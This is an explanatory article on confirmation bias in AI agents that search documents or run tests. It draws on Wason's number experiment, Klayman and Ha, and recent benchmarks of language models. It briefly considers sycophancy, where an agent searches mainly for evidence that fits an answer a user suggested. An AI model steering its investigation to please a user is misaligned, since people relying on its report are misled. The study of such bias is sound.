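# Detecting confirmation bias in how AI agents gather evidence

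## What does it mean for an agent to investigate one-sidedly?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for or interpret evidence in a way that favours a belief one already holds. Francis Bacon described it in 1620, and psychologists have run experiments on it in people since about 1960. Researchers now also look for it in AI agents, which are language models (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that use tools in steps, for example to search, open documents or run tests, before they answer. An agent chooses which evidence to gather, so it can read every page it opens correctly and still reach a wrong answer because it missed other relevant pages.

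That failure is hard to see in the finished report. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine "deep research" agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations, in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. The usual checks on such a report test whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. A report can pass all of these checks and still rest on a one-sided set of documents.

### How an agent gathers evidence

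Suppose a user asks an agent whether a recent software update caused a rise in crashes. An agent's hypothesis is the answer it is testing at a given step, and here the question supplies one, that the update caused the rise. The agent writes a query, and a search tool returns a result list, usually titles with a line or two of text from each document. Those documents have surfaced, but the agent has not read them. It opens some, meaning it reads them in full, and then either writes another query or stops and answers. The search record is the log of the queries, results, openings, tests and final answer.

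Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a small version of this process in which every step is visible. Their agents have one tool that returns up to three documents for a query and another that opens a single document. In the confirmation bias experiments, an agent gets eight tool calls in total and must answer once it has used them. In a companion experiment with a limit of three calls, Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 had to find out who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. It searched once, opened two of the three documents returned, found a different name in each, and declined to choose between them.

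An agent's stopping rule determines when it stops gathering evidence. The rule can be a fixed budget or the agent's own judgement that it has enough, and many systems combine the two. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), for example, the agent works out after each document what information it still lacks and which document to read next, and it stops reading when it submits an answer or runs out of budget.

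An agent can also gather evidence by running tests instead of reading documents. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game in which the model guesses a hidden rule, proposes three numbers, learns whether they fit the rule, and guesses again. The agent in the crash case could run a similar test by removing the update from one machine and watching what happens. The evidence gathered consists of the items an agent opens and the test results it produces.

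A preference for one answer can enter at any of these steps. An agent that suspects the update caused the crashes may search for "update crash bug" instead of the more open "causes of crashes this month". It doesn't control how the search tool ranks documents, but its wording affects which ones the tool finds. It may then open the documents whose titles fit its suspicion. Finally, it may stop searching when it finds a supporting document but continue when it finds an opposing one. This bias in stopping is easy to overlook because the agent's earlier queries and choices of what to open could all be fair.

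Each step also influences the next, so an agent can end up investigating one-sidedly through choices that each look sensible given the one before. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies documents that introduce a name or relation that appears in the agent's next query but in none of its earlier ones. Suppose the first document the agent opens blames a graphics driver that came with the update. The next query may well be about that driver, and most of the results will then be about the update too. Xiao and colleagues describe the resulting spiral, in which an early supporting document leads to similar queries, the agent opens more supporting results, and it stops before it reaches the counterevidence.

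### Confirming and opposing evidence

More precisely, evidence supports, or confirms, a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and opposes the hypothesis if it is less probable. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing its probability if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The ratio is above 1 for supporting evidence, below 1 for opposing evidence, and exactly 1 for evidence that has no bearing on the hypothesis.

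McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, works through an example with two kinds of imaginary creature, Gloms and Fizos, who live on a planet in equal numbers. Of the Gloms, 10 percent wear hula hoops; of the Fizos, 50 percent do. A visitor meets a creature, supposes that it is a Glom, and asks whether it wears a hula hoop. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 0.1/0.5, or 1/5. The ratio of a "no" is 0.9/0.5, or 9/5. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief, then takes a simple form:

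odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The visitor chooses the question but can't control the answer. The odds that the creature is a Glom start at 1 to 1. After a "yes" they are 1 to 5, so the probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. After a "no" they are 9 to 5, so the probability rises to about 0.64. The opposing answer, "yes", moves the visitor's belief by 33 percentage points and the confirming answer, "no", by only 14, although a tally would count each as one item.

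According to *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological research (Nickerson, 1998), people tend to consider how well an observation fits the hypothesis they favour but forget the other half of the ratio, which is how well it would fit if that hypothesis were false. In the crash case, a complaint from a user whose program crashed the day after the update fits the suspicion. But if crashes rose for some unrelated reason, plenty of users would still have had a crash the day after the update, and plenty would have blamed it, so the ratio is probably not far above 1. By contrast, a log in which crashes rise just as fast on machines that never received the update would be surprising if the update were the cause and quite unsurprising if it were not.

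"False" can cover several rival explanations, and the same document may have a different ratio against each. If the crashes began on the day of the update, that is strong evidence against slowly failing hardware as the cause, but no evidence against a new version of the operating system that came out the same morning.

### What makes gathering biased

Nickerson contrasts looking for evidence on all sides of a question, then drawing the conclusion it seems to support as a whole, with building a case for a conclusion already drawn. He uses "confirmation bias" to mean case-building that the person doesn't notice, which he describes as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". The part of this definition that applies to an agent's search is the acquisition of evidence.

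He also separates a motivated form of the bias, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated one, in which they treat evidence one-sidedly even though they have no stake in the answer. He thinks experiments have documented both. Because the bias can be unmotivated, one can look for it in a language model without first settling whether the model wants anything. The word "unwitting" is harder to apply to a model, but the pattern in behaviour can carry over. An agent gathers evidence with a confirmation bias if holding a hypothesis changes what it searches for, what it opens or when it stops, so that it tends to collect evidence for the hypothesis and miss evidence against it.

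An agent can gather evidence selectively without investigating one-sidedly. With only eight tool calls, it has to leave nearly everything unread, and it uses its hypothesis to decide where to begin. If it suspects the update is at fault, reading the release notes early makes sense, since they could weaken that suspicion as easily as strengthen it. Jhaveri and colleagues describe confirmation bias as seeking evidence that supports a belief rather than challenges it, but they also acknowledge that testing cases that fit one's hypothesis is not necessarily biased.

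McKenzie defines confirmation bias more narrowly, as testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically produces too much confidence in it. On that definition a one-sided search may be harmless, since an investigator who knows that supporting evidence was easy to find can discount it at the end. McKenzie is right that a biased search need not produce a wrong answer. But a one-sided search is at least inefficient, as he agrees, and anyone who relies on the agent's answer has to hope that it made the correction. Nickerson's wider definition seems more useful for judging the search itself.

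Biased weighing is one of several things that can be mistaken for biased gathering. An agent that opens five documents on each side and then dismisses the five it disagrees with is weighing evidence badly, but its gathering is not biased. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat selecting new information, evaluating it, and retrieving information from memory as separate points at which judgement can go wrong. Hahn and Harris (2014) argue in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that weighing has a clear standard, because Bayes' theorem fixes how far a given piece of evidence should move a belief, and that standards for a good search are much harder to specify.

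Confirmation bias can be hard to distinguish from agreement with the user. In some of their runs, Xiao and Yu add a remark to the question in which the user names a person as the probable answer, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. This is a seeded hypothesis, an answer planted in the agent's instructions before it searches to see how its search changes. If the agent then looks mainly for evidence about that person, the explanation could be confirmation bias, sycophancy (the habit of pleasing the user) or plain trust. Trust is not always a mistake, since a user who has watched the crashes happen may know something. Xiao and Yu accept that all three could explain the effects of their user-supplied seeds. They also ran a version in which the agent states its own initial hypothesis before searching, and found smaller and less consistent effects. This doesn't show which explanation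 is right, because the agents' own guesses differed from the planted ones in content and in how often they were correct.

An agent's search may also look one-sided simply because the agent repeats the user's words in its query, and a keyword search then returns documents that contain those words. In Xiao and Yu's set-up, it is hard to tell this apart from a search driven by preference.

An agent can also end up with a lopsided set of documents through lack of skill. If the evidence that clears the update is in engineering logs full of abbreviations, an unskilled agent will miss it. Bias can be distinguished from lack of skill by whether the agent would miss different evidence if it started with the opposite hypothesis. An unskilled agent that initially believed the update was not to blame would presumably miss the same logs and end up with documents that count against its own view. A biased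 agent with that starting belief would find different documents. Psychologists have not always distinguished bias from lack of skill; Hahn and Harris observe that the literature has used "bias" for both systematic deviation and mere error.

Finally, an agent may argue one side because someone told it to. Nickerson's examples are attorneys and debaters, whose job is to make a case and who deceive nobody by doing so. He concedes that deliberate and unwitting selection of evidence are hard to tell apart in people in practice. It should often be easier with an agent, because its instructions state the assignment. Some instructions are ambiguous, though. "Find out how the update broke our app" sounds like a request to investigate, but it already assumes that the update is at fault.

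### One search and a disposition to search

To call a search biased is to claim that the agent's hypothesis affected its choices, and that it would have chosen differently with a different hypothesis. A search record contains only the choices from one run under one hypothesis, so it doesn't show what the agent would have chosen under another.

In statistics, the bias of an estimator (a procedure for estimating some quantity from a sample) is the difference between its average result over many samples and the true value. A single estimate that is far off is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased procedure sometimes produces one too. Hahn and Harris draw on this definition and warn that one error is not enough to establish bias. The warning applies strongly to language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may search differently for the same question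 from one run to the next.

Nickerson recounts an objection that Wetherick raised in 1962 to experiments in which people try to discover a rule about triples of numbers. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 as a test may have picked it because it fits their current idea, "numbers increasing by two", or because they want to rule out another idea, "even numbers in ascending order". An observer cannot tell which without knowing what the person had in mind. Jhaveri and colleagues remove part of this doubt by making the model state its guess before every test, but an agent that browses documents need not state a guess before it opens one.

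An agent that gathers opposing documents may still be investigating one-sidedly. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people sometimes seek out information against their own view in order to explain it away, so both seeking and avoiding opposing evidence can be signs of the same motive. The finished report helps even less than the search record. Xiao and colleagues note that readers cannot tell from it whether a one-sided set of documents resulted from what the search tool exposed, what the agent selected or when it stopped. They argue that measuring how a search method affects the evidence requires changing the method, running the agent again and comparing the results.

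In the only run of the crash case so far, the agent opened ten documents and answered that the update caused the rise in crashes. Eight of the documents support that claim and two oppose it. A biased search could produce this split, but so could a fair one if most of the available evidence pointed to the update.

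## How is the share of confirming evidence measured, and what has it shown?

In the crash case, eight of the ten documents the agent opened (80 percent) supported its answer. The most common way to look for confirmation bias is to calculate this share and treat a high one as a sign of bias. But researchers calculate the share from different things, and the same agent can score high on one measure and low on another.

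### What researchers count

Suppose the agent also picked five machines to test, three with the update and two without, and checked whether crashes had risen on each. If the update is to blame, crashes should have risen only on the three updated machines.

An updated machine fits the hypothesis, so checking one is a positive test, in which the agent expects the answer "yes, crashes rose". Checking a machine without the update is a negative test. Three of the agent's five tests are positive, a share of 60 percent.

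Now suppose that crashes rose on only one of the updated machines, and also on one of the machines without the update. The updated machine that got worse and the machine without the update that didn't both agree with the hypothesis, and the other three results go against it. The share of confirming results is then 40 percent, while the share of supporting documents is still 80 percent.

The share of positive tests depends only on what the agent chose to examine. It can be 100 percent even in an investigation that refutes the hypothesis, since every updated machine the agent checks might be working normally. The share of confirming results also depends on the facts, so a high share may only mean that the hypothesis is true. The share of supporting documents depends on what people have written, what the search tool returned and what the agent opened, and someone has to judge which side each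 document supports. Xiao and colleagues score each document between -1 and 1, where the sign gives the side and the size gives the strength of the evidence.

### Wason's number experiment

The share of positive tests comes from a psychology experiment. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to find it. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and after each one Wason told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Anyone who announced a wrong rule was told so and continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

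The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", but Wason deliberately chose starting numbers that suggest a narrower one, such as "numbers increasing by two". A student who assumes the narrower rule and proposes 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24 gets a yes each time, and could go on getting yeses indefinitely. Only a triple that breaks the narrower rule but fits the real one, such as 1-2-3, can show the student that the real rule is wider.

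Of the 29 students, six got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Jhaveri and colleagues count 21 who eventually found it.

To measure how the students had tested their ideas, Wason compared each written reason with the triple it accompanied and with every later triple, then divided the number of incompatible pairs by the number of compatible ones. One first-year student proposed 8-10-12 ("two added each time"), then 14-16-18 and 20-22-24 (both as even numbers in order), then 1-3-5 (two added again), and announced that the rule was to keep adding two. The triple 1-3-5 is incompatible with "even numbers in order", and she had given that reason twice, so it produces two incompatible pairs. The other eight pairs are compatible, so her ratio is 0.25.

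A third-year student who got the rule right first time proposed nine triples. She went from even numbers increasing by two to even numbers increasing by four, tried a decreasing set, and ended with arbitrary ascending numbers such as 1-17-23. Counted the same way, her ratio is above 2. Every triple that either woman proposed fits the reason written beside it, but they differed in how readily they moved on to a new idea. Wason's ratio is sensitive to that as well as to deliberate attempts to disprove an idea. Earlier studies had checked whether students' triples were consistent with their previous hypotheses. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* instead examines whether the hypotheses themselves were compatible with earlier hypotheses, because behaviour that looks like confirmation may reflect a sensible way of testing.

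The mean ratio was 1.79 for the six students who were right at their first announcement and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Ratios of this kind are awkward to read, but they convert easily:

share of positive tests = 1 / (1 + ratio)

A ratio of 1 means that half the tests were positive, and a ratio of 0 means that all of them were. Wason's ratios convert to positive shares of about 36 percent for the successful students and 81 percent for the others. These shares are approximate because Wason averaged the ratios of individual students. Fifteen of the 22 unsuccessful students had no incompatible cases, so their share was 100 percent. The remaining seven must have had an average ratio of about 0.75 to bring the group's mean to 0.24, which means the group's average share was at least 86 percent.

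The successful students also ran more tests, averaging 8 before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the others. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of testing an idea differently from the benefit of testing it for longer. A ratio of 0 also doesn't show that a student wanted to protect a favourite idea. Wason considers that some students may have mistaken the task for a number-series puzzle, in which only one rule is supposed to fit.

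He also reported that the successful students got a "no" to 21 percent of their triples, and the unsuccessful students to 4 percent. A "no" can agree with the student's hypothesis, so these percentages don't measure evidence against it. For example, a student who believes the rule is "numbers increasing by two" and proposes 6-4-2 expects a "no". In Wason's game, only a "yes" to a triple that breaks the hypothesis refutes it.

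### The same game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the game for language models and varied the rule. A game might start from the triple 97, 67, 37, which satisfies four rules: all the numbers are prime, at least one is prime, all are positive, and none is larger than the one before it. The hidden rule is one of these four. The model has 45 turns, each with one guess and one test. Unlike Wason's students, it isn't told whether its guesses are right, and the game continues even after a correct one. Each model played 80 games, with 16 hidden rules and five starting triples for each rule.

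In an example game, the hidden rule is "all even" and the starting triple is (12, -36, -36). The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal and proposes (2, 4, 4) and then (4, 6, 6). It gets a yes both times and repeats its guess.

To classify a test like 2-4-4, Jhaveri and colleagues have a second language model translate the latest guess into a short Python function, and then run the function on the triple. If it returns "true", the test is compatible with the guess, and otherwise it is incompatible. They then pool the tests:

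ratio = incompatible tests in all games / compatible tests in all games

When a model solves a game, only its tests up to the first correct guess count. If it never solves the game, all 45 tests count, so failed games weigh more heavily. The measure is a ratio of totals, so it converts exactly to a share of all the tests counted. It is not quite the same as Wason's ratio because it compares each triple only with the guess stated just before it, so it would be unwise to compare his students' numbers directly with the models'.

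The classification seems reliable. One of the researchers checked 200 cases by hand and agreed with the program on 197. It is less certain that a stated guess is what the model "believes". When the researchers took 100 guesses by one small model and had it guess again ten times from the same point, the new guesses agreed with the original about 82 percent of the time. The program also checks only whether a triple fits the guess, not why the model chose it, so if a model tries to propose a fitting triple but makes a mistake, the program counts it as a negative test.

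Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven models because they tested three of their eight models both with and without reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long train of thought before it answers. The table shows the results with instructions close to Wason's and no further advice. The last column converts the ratios to shares.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Games solved | Ratio | Share of positive tests |
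|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6% | 0.35 | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21% | 0.15 | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23% | 0.72 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34% | 0.19 | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41% | 0.14 | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 21% | 0.37 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | on | 35% | 0.32 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 0.25 | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50% | 0.36 | 73% |
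| Gemini-2.5-Pro | on | 73% | 0.66 | 60% |

Every ratio is below 1, and Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that all eleven favour confirmatory tests. All eleven do use more positive tests than negative ones, but an even split is not necessarily unbiased. Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that which kind of test is better depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

They then tried two pieces of advice that psychologists had developed for people. The "Think-in-Opposites" prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The "Dual-Goal" prompt tells the model to find two rules, one for triples that conform, called DAX, and one for triples that don't, called MED. In reasoning mode, average success rose from 42 percent to 56 percent with the two prompts' results pooled, and the ratio also rose. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest success rate, 78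 percent, with either prompt. Without reasoning mode, neither prompt changed the ratio by more than chance would explain, though Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points and Dual-Goal lowered it by about the same amount.

Models can also be trained to follow the advice without being prompted. Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and fine-tuned the model on its own proposals. It then solved 64 percent of the test games without the prompt, up from 41 percent, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. Its success rate also rose from 57 to 77 percent in the Blicket test, a game developmental psychologists designed for children, in which the player has to work out which objects, in what combination, switch on a machine. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, showed no clear gain in the Blicket test after the same training, but it got better at correcting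 its mistakes in competition mathematics.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2-Chat, on a version of the game that uses words instead of numbers. Again, models with a higher share of positive tests solved fewer games. Xiao and Yu tested even newer models, but on document searches. A planted answer had a large effect on which documents OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened, but no detectable effect on which ones Anthropic's Opus 5 opened. Models from the same period can evidently differ a great deal, so newer models may not test number rules as the Qwen3 models did.

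### Does a higher ratio lead to success?

Jhaveri and colleagues report that a higher ratio is associated with more success, both with and without reasoning mode. In their published figures, the rank correlation (1 if the two orderings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated) is about 0.75 with reasoning mode and 0.54 without. The points are not independent, because each model appears three times, once with the plain instructions and once with each of the two prompts.

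Across only the eleven runs with plain instructions, the correlation between the ratio and success falls to just 0.11 or so, because turning on reasoning mode raised success and lowered the ratio for all three Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B went from solving 6 percent of games to 21 percent, while its ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.15 and its share of positive tests rose from 74 to 87 percent. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode had the lowest ratio of the eleven, which would make it the most biased by that measure, yet it solved more games than all but two of the others. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that reduced confirmation bias does not explain the gains from reasoning.

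To win, a model has to generate the right rule at some point. If the rule is "at least one number is prime", well-chosen tests won't help a model that never generates that guess. Reasoning mode presumably helps a model generate better guesses and keep track of which ones earlier answers have ruled out.

Models sometimes solved a game without testing anything. GPT-4o, with the plain instructions, solved nine games out of 80, all with its opening guess, before it had proposed any triples. Its ratio of 0.25 therefore comes entirely from the games it lost. Qwen3-14B without reasoning mode also got most of its successes from the opening guess, which was right in 18 percent of its games, compared with 23 percent solved overall. For these models, the relation between ratio and success is weak evidence of whether their tests were any good.

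Jhaveri and colleagues saw part of this problem. A model might succeed because the rules it finds natural happen to be the ones in the games. So they ran a simpler version, giving three Qwen3 models in reasoning mode a list of candidate rules and telling them that all the rules were equally likely. The ratio still correlated with success, but only at 0.34. In the same experiment, the Think-in-Opposites prompt raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79 percent. They suggest that the game had become too easy for exploration to matter much. That may be right, since a model that solves four games in five without the prompt has little room to improve.

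Comparing prompts gives better evidence of cause than comparing models, because the model and the games stay the same. The results make it plausible that more negative testing helps, but the prompts also change other things. Dual-Goal asks for two rules instead of one, and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode wrote about twice as much per turn under it. For QwQ-32B, Think-in-Opposites barely changed the ratio, leaving it at 0.37, yet success rose from 50 to 59 percent. Dual-Goal more than doubled the same model's ratio, to 0.81, and success rose to 58 percent. If the ratio explained most of the improvement, Dual-Goal should have raised success much more than Think-in-Opposites did.

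Fine-tuning also raised success without clearly changing the ratio. After Qwen3-8B was trained on proposals that the larger Qwen3-32B made without any special prompt, its success rose from 21 to 44 percent, while its ratio went from 0.15 to 0.22, a change small enough to be due to chance. On the Blicket test, Think-in-Opposites raised the ratio of Qwen3-32B without reasoning mode from 1.00 to 1.33, but success fell from 64 to 56 percent.

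The correlation is probably not an accident. If two versions of one model play the same game in the same mode, and one has a much higher ratio, it is reasonable to expect that version to do better. But the evidence does not support using the ratio to rank different models by how biased they are, and it doesn't show how much of any improvement comes from negative tests. It also doesn't establish that a low ratio is a bias, since a low ratio can come from a sensible strategy, a failure to imagine other rules, or a preference for the current guess.

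The ratio is even harder to apply to an agent that reads documents, because a few lines of code can't determine which documents fit its hypothesis. When the agent in the crash case opens a page called "Known issues in the latest update", someone has to judge whether the agent expected the page to support its hypothesis, and the title alone may not show this.

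## Is it biased to look for confirming cases?

Because of the rule Wason chose for his experiment, students who proposed only triples that fitted their guess could never have found out that the guess was wrong. Klayman and Ha showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that with some other rules, the same kind of test would have refuted the guess almost at once.

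The philosopher Karl Popper had urged scientists to try to refute their hypotheses, and Wason thought his students were doing the opposite. But following Popper's advice means running whichever test is most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether that is a positive test or a negative one (a test of a case the hypothesis predicts will fail). Klayman and Ha therefore treat the preference for positive tests as a rule of thumb, the "positive test strategy", that works well in some situations and badly in others.

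### How the guess relates to the true rule

Suppose a player of the number game guesses that each number is two more than the one before. The guess picks out a set of triples, and so does the true rule. The two sets can relate in five ways.

| Relation | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute the guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Each number is two more than the one before | No | No |
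| Guess too narrow | The numbers increase | No | Yes: 1-2-3 gets a "yes" |
| Guess too broad | Consecutive even numbers, in ascending order | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | No |
| Partial overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| Disjoint | The numbers decrease | Yes: 6-8-10 gets a "no" | Yes: 9-5-1 gets a "yes" |

A positive test always gets the expected "yes" if the guess is too narrow, as in Wason's game. But if the guess is too broad, every triple that breaks it also breaks the rule, so a negative test always gets the expected "no". A player who ran only negative tests in that case would be as stuck as Wason's students were, and could become just as confident.

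When the sets partly overlap, either kind of test can refute the guess, but a particular test may not. If the rule is "three even numbers", the positive test 8-10-12 gets a "yes" and the negative test 1-2-5 gets a "no", and both answers agree with the wrong guess. The sets cannot be disjoint in Wason's game, because 2-4-6 fits both the guess and the rule. If the guess is identical to the rule, no test can refute it, but the player can't prove it right without checking every possible triple.

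In the crash case, the agent suspects that crashes rose on the machines with the update. This hypothesis would be too narrow if the cause were a graphics driver that came with the update but that some people had also installed separately. Checking more updated machines wouldn't reveal this. The hypothesis would be too broad if the update caused crashes only on machines with an old graphics card, and then the agent should check more updated machines.

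### Which test refutes a wrong hypothesis more often?

An investigator usually doesn't know which relation holds. Klayman and Ha therefore compare the chances that each kind of test will refute a hypothesis that is in fact wrong:

chance for a positive test = cases that fit the hypothesis but not the rule / all cases that fit the hypothesis

chance for a negative test = cases that fit the rule but not the hypothesis / all cases that do not fit the hypothesis

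Suppose the company has 1,000 machines. The update is on 100 of them, crashes rose on 100, and 50 are in both groups. The hypothesis is that crashes rose on the updated machines and on no others. If the agent picks an updated machine at random, the chance that crashes did not rise on it is 50 percent. If it picks a machine without the update, the chance that crashes did rise on it is 50 out of 900, or about 5.6 percent. A positive test, which checks an updated machine, is therefore nine times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a check of a machine without the update.

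Each group contains 50 counterexamples, and this is no coincidence. When the hypothesis and the rule cover the same number of cases, the hypothesis must wrongly leave out one case for every case it wrongly includes. The difference is in how many other cases surround the counterexamples. Let p be the fraction of all cases that the hypothesis covers, and also the fraction that the rule covers. Let w be the fraction of all cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes. The chances are then w/p for a positive test and w/(1 − p) for a negative test, and dividing one by the other gives

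chance for a positive test / chance for a negative test = (1 − p) / p

The size of the error, w, cancels out, so an investigator can use this formula without knowing how wrong the hypothesis is. If p is 1 percent, a positive test is 99 times as likely as a negative test to refute the hypothesis. At 50 percent the two tests are equally likely to refute it, and above that a negative test is more likely to.

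This is why positive tests work better for rare phenomena. Schizophrenia affects less than 1 percent of people. A researcher with a theory about who develops it could look for missed cases among everyone predicted to be safe, but would have to examine many people to find one. Healthy people among those predicted to be at risk are much easier to find, and they count against the theory just as much. Klayman and Ha think most real questions are about rare things. McKenzie agrees, noting that people look for the causes of plane crashes and not of normal flights.

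Rarity alone does not guarantee that positive tests have the advantage, though. Wason's rule covers only about a sixth of all triples, because only one of the six possible orders of three different numbers is ascending. Positive tests still failed in his game because the typical guess lay entirely inside the rule and covered far fewer triples. The formula assumes that the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. If it covers too many, but still less than half of all cases, positive tests keep their advantage. If it covers too few, which test is better depends on the details. Suppose the update was on only 20 machines, and crashes rose on all 20 and on 80 others. A positive test could never refute the hypothesis, while a negative test would do so about 8 percent of the time.

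But the agent can also start from machines where it knows that crashes rose and check whether they have the update. In the example with 20 updated machines, 80 of the 100 machines with more crashes lack the update, so a single check would refute the hypothesis 80 percent of the time. Klayman and Ha count this, too, as part of the positive test strategy, because the investigator looks where the phenomenon is present. Like a negative test, it finds cases that the hypothesis leaves out, but it finds them much faster when the phenomenon is rare. Wason's students couldn't do this because he gave them only one triple they knew fit the rule, whereas an agent investigating crashes can usually get a list of crash reports.

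The investigator may also care more about one kind of error than the other. An employer may worry more about hiring someone incompetent than about turning down someone good, so it has reason to check how the people it hired are doing. A doctor who screens for a dangerous infectious disease worries more about missed cases, so she has reason to recheck patients who tested negative.

### Several hypotheses at once

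These calculations concern a single hypothesis. *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) considers an investigator who wants to find the true rule among many. If the investigator knows all the candidate rules and they are equally plausible, the best test is a case that fits half of them, because either answer eliminates half. With 32 candidates, a case that fits only one will usually eliminate just that one.

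But people can't keep 32 rules in mind. Most rules also cover only a minority of cases, so a case picked at random will tend to fit fewer than half of them. Choosing a case that fits the one rule a person has in mind brings the number closer to half. *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (Austerweil and Griffiths, 2011) proves a similar result for a narrower situation, in which each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence.

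Navarro and Perfors's argument weakens as the tester knows more of the remaining candidates. It hardly applies to the version of the number game in which Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a list of the possible rules. A language model can also write its own list of thirty candidates and check a proposed test against each, so it probably has less reason than a person to rely on positive tests.

People seem to respond to rarity to some extent. In *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination* (Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2014), 180 people sorted drawings of plankton into those rich in a fictional substance and those poor in it. The researchers told them that 25, 50 or 75 percent were rich, and let them ask for labelled examples of either kind. The most common approach throughout was to ask for equal numbers of each. But when one kind was rarer, more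 people asked mainly for that kind, even when it was the "poor" one. Across all conditions, 52 percent of requests were for rich plankton, so any preference for positive examples was slight. The shift towards the rarer kind was clear only in the trials with high scores.

A similar experiment with agents would be informative, although asking for a labelled example differs somewhat from testing a case of one's own choice. If an agent's share of positive tests stays high however common the phenomenon is, the agent is probably following a fixed habit. If the share falls as the phenomenon becomes more common, the agent is adapting to the task.

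### A test that would come out the same either way

The value of a test depends on how much its result would be expected to differ if the hypothesis were false. Psychologists call this the test's diagnosticity. A test is worthless if every possible result has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. This applies both to tests that look for confirming cases and to tests that look for disconfirming ones.

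Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. They often chose to ask, "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" The question has low diagnosticity, because introverts and extroverts give similar answers. That is the problem with it, though some psychologists had taken such choices as evidence of confirmation bias. Asking a suspected introvert "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, and a much more useful one.

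McKenzie's imaginary creatures show that a positive test can be much less informative than a negative one. Hula hoops are worn by 10 percent of Gloms and 50 percent of Fizos, while 72 percent of Gloms and 68 percent of Fizos play the harmonica. For a visitor who suspects that a creature is a Glom, the harmonica question is a positive test, because a Glom would probably answer "yes". The hula hoop question is a negative test, because a Glom would probably answer "no".

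To compare the questions, one can work out how far each is likely to move the visitor's belief. A "yes" about hula hoops moves it by 33 percentage points and a "no" by 14, and the visitor should expect a "yes" 30 percent of the time. The average movement is

0.3 × 33 + 0.7 × 14 = about 20 percentage points

The same calculation for the harmonica gives only 2 points. By this measure the negative test is ten times as valuable, but a different pair of percentages could easily reverse that. Suppose 90 percent of Gloms and 50 percent of Fizos gurgle. Asking about gurgling is a positive test, worth exactly as much as asking about hula hoops. According to McKenzie, diagnosticity strongly influences which questions people choose, but between two equally diagnostic questions they tend to prefer the positive one.

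The two halves of the sum are equal, at about 10 points each. Klayman and Ha prove that this always holds. When the opposing result is the less probable one, it moves belief further, and the larger change exactly offsets the lower probability. So refutation has no special value on this measure when evidence is uncertain. They also tried a measure based on the logarithm of the odds, where refutations usually contribute more. A test does not score higher on either measure merely for being negative.

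In the crash case, searching for complaints from people who installed the update is a positive test with low diagnosticity. A negative test can be just as useless, such as confirming that crashes did not rise on a machine that was switched off all month.

How diagnostic a test is also depends on which alternative the hypothesis is compared with. *A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, a forum post, recommends asking whether one's hypothesis is "too strong", which works well for the number game. A commenter on the post objects that a hypothesis can be wrong in other ways, and suggests finding the second-best explanation and then a test that separates it from the best. The commenter thinks people tend to test a cherished hypothesis against rivals that were never plausible. For example, an agent could compare the update with the possibility that nothing has changed, and collect a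 lot of evidence that something has, without testing whether the graphics driver is to blame.

### A benchmark in which negative tests pay

The strongest evidence that positive testing harms language models comes from games in which the hypothesis is usually too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the 100 games in FALSIFYBENCH this way. Each game has a hidden category, such as "animal", and three starting words that the researchers chose from a narrower category inside it. One game starts with "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates. A player that guesses "vertebrates" can name one vertebrate after another and always hear that they conform.

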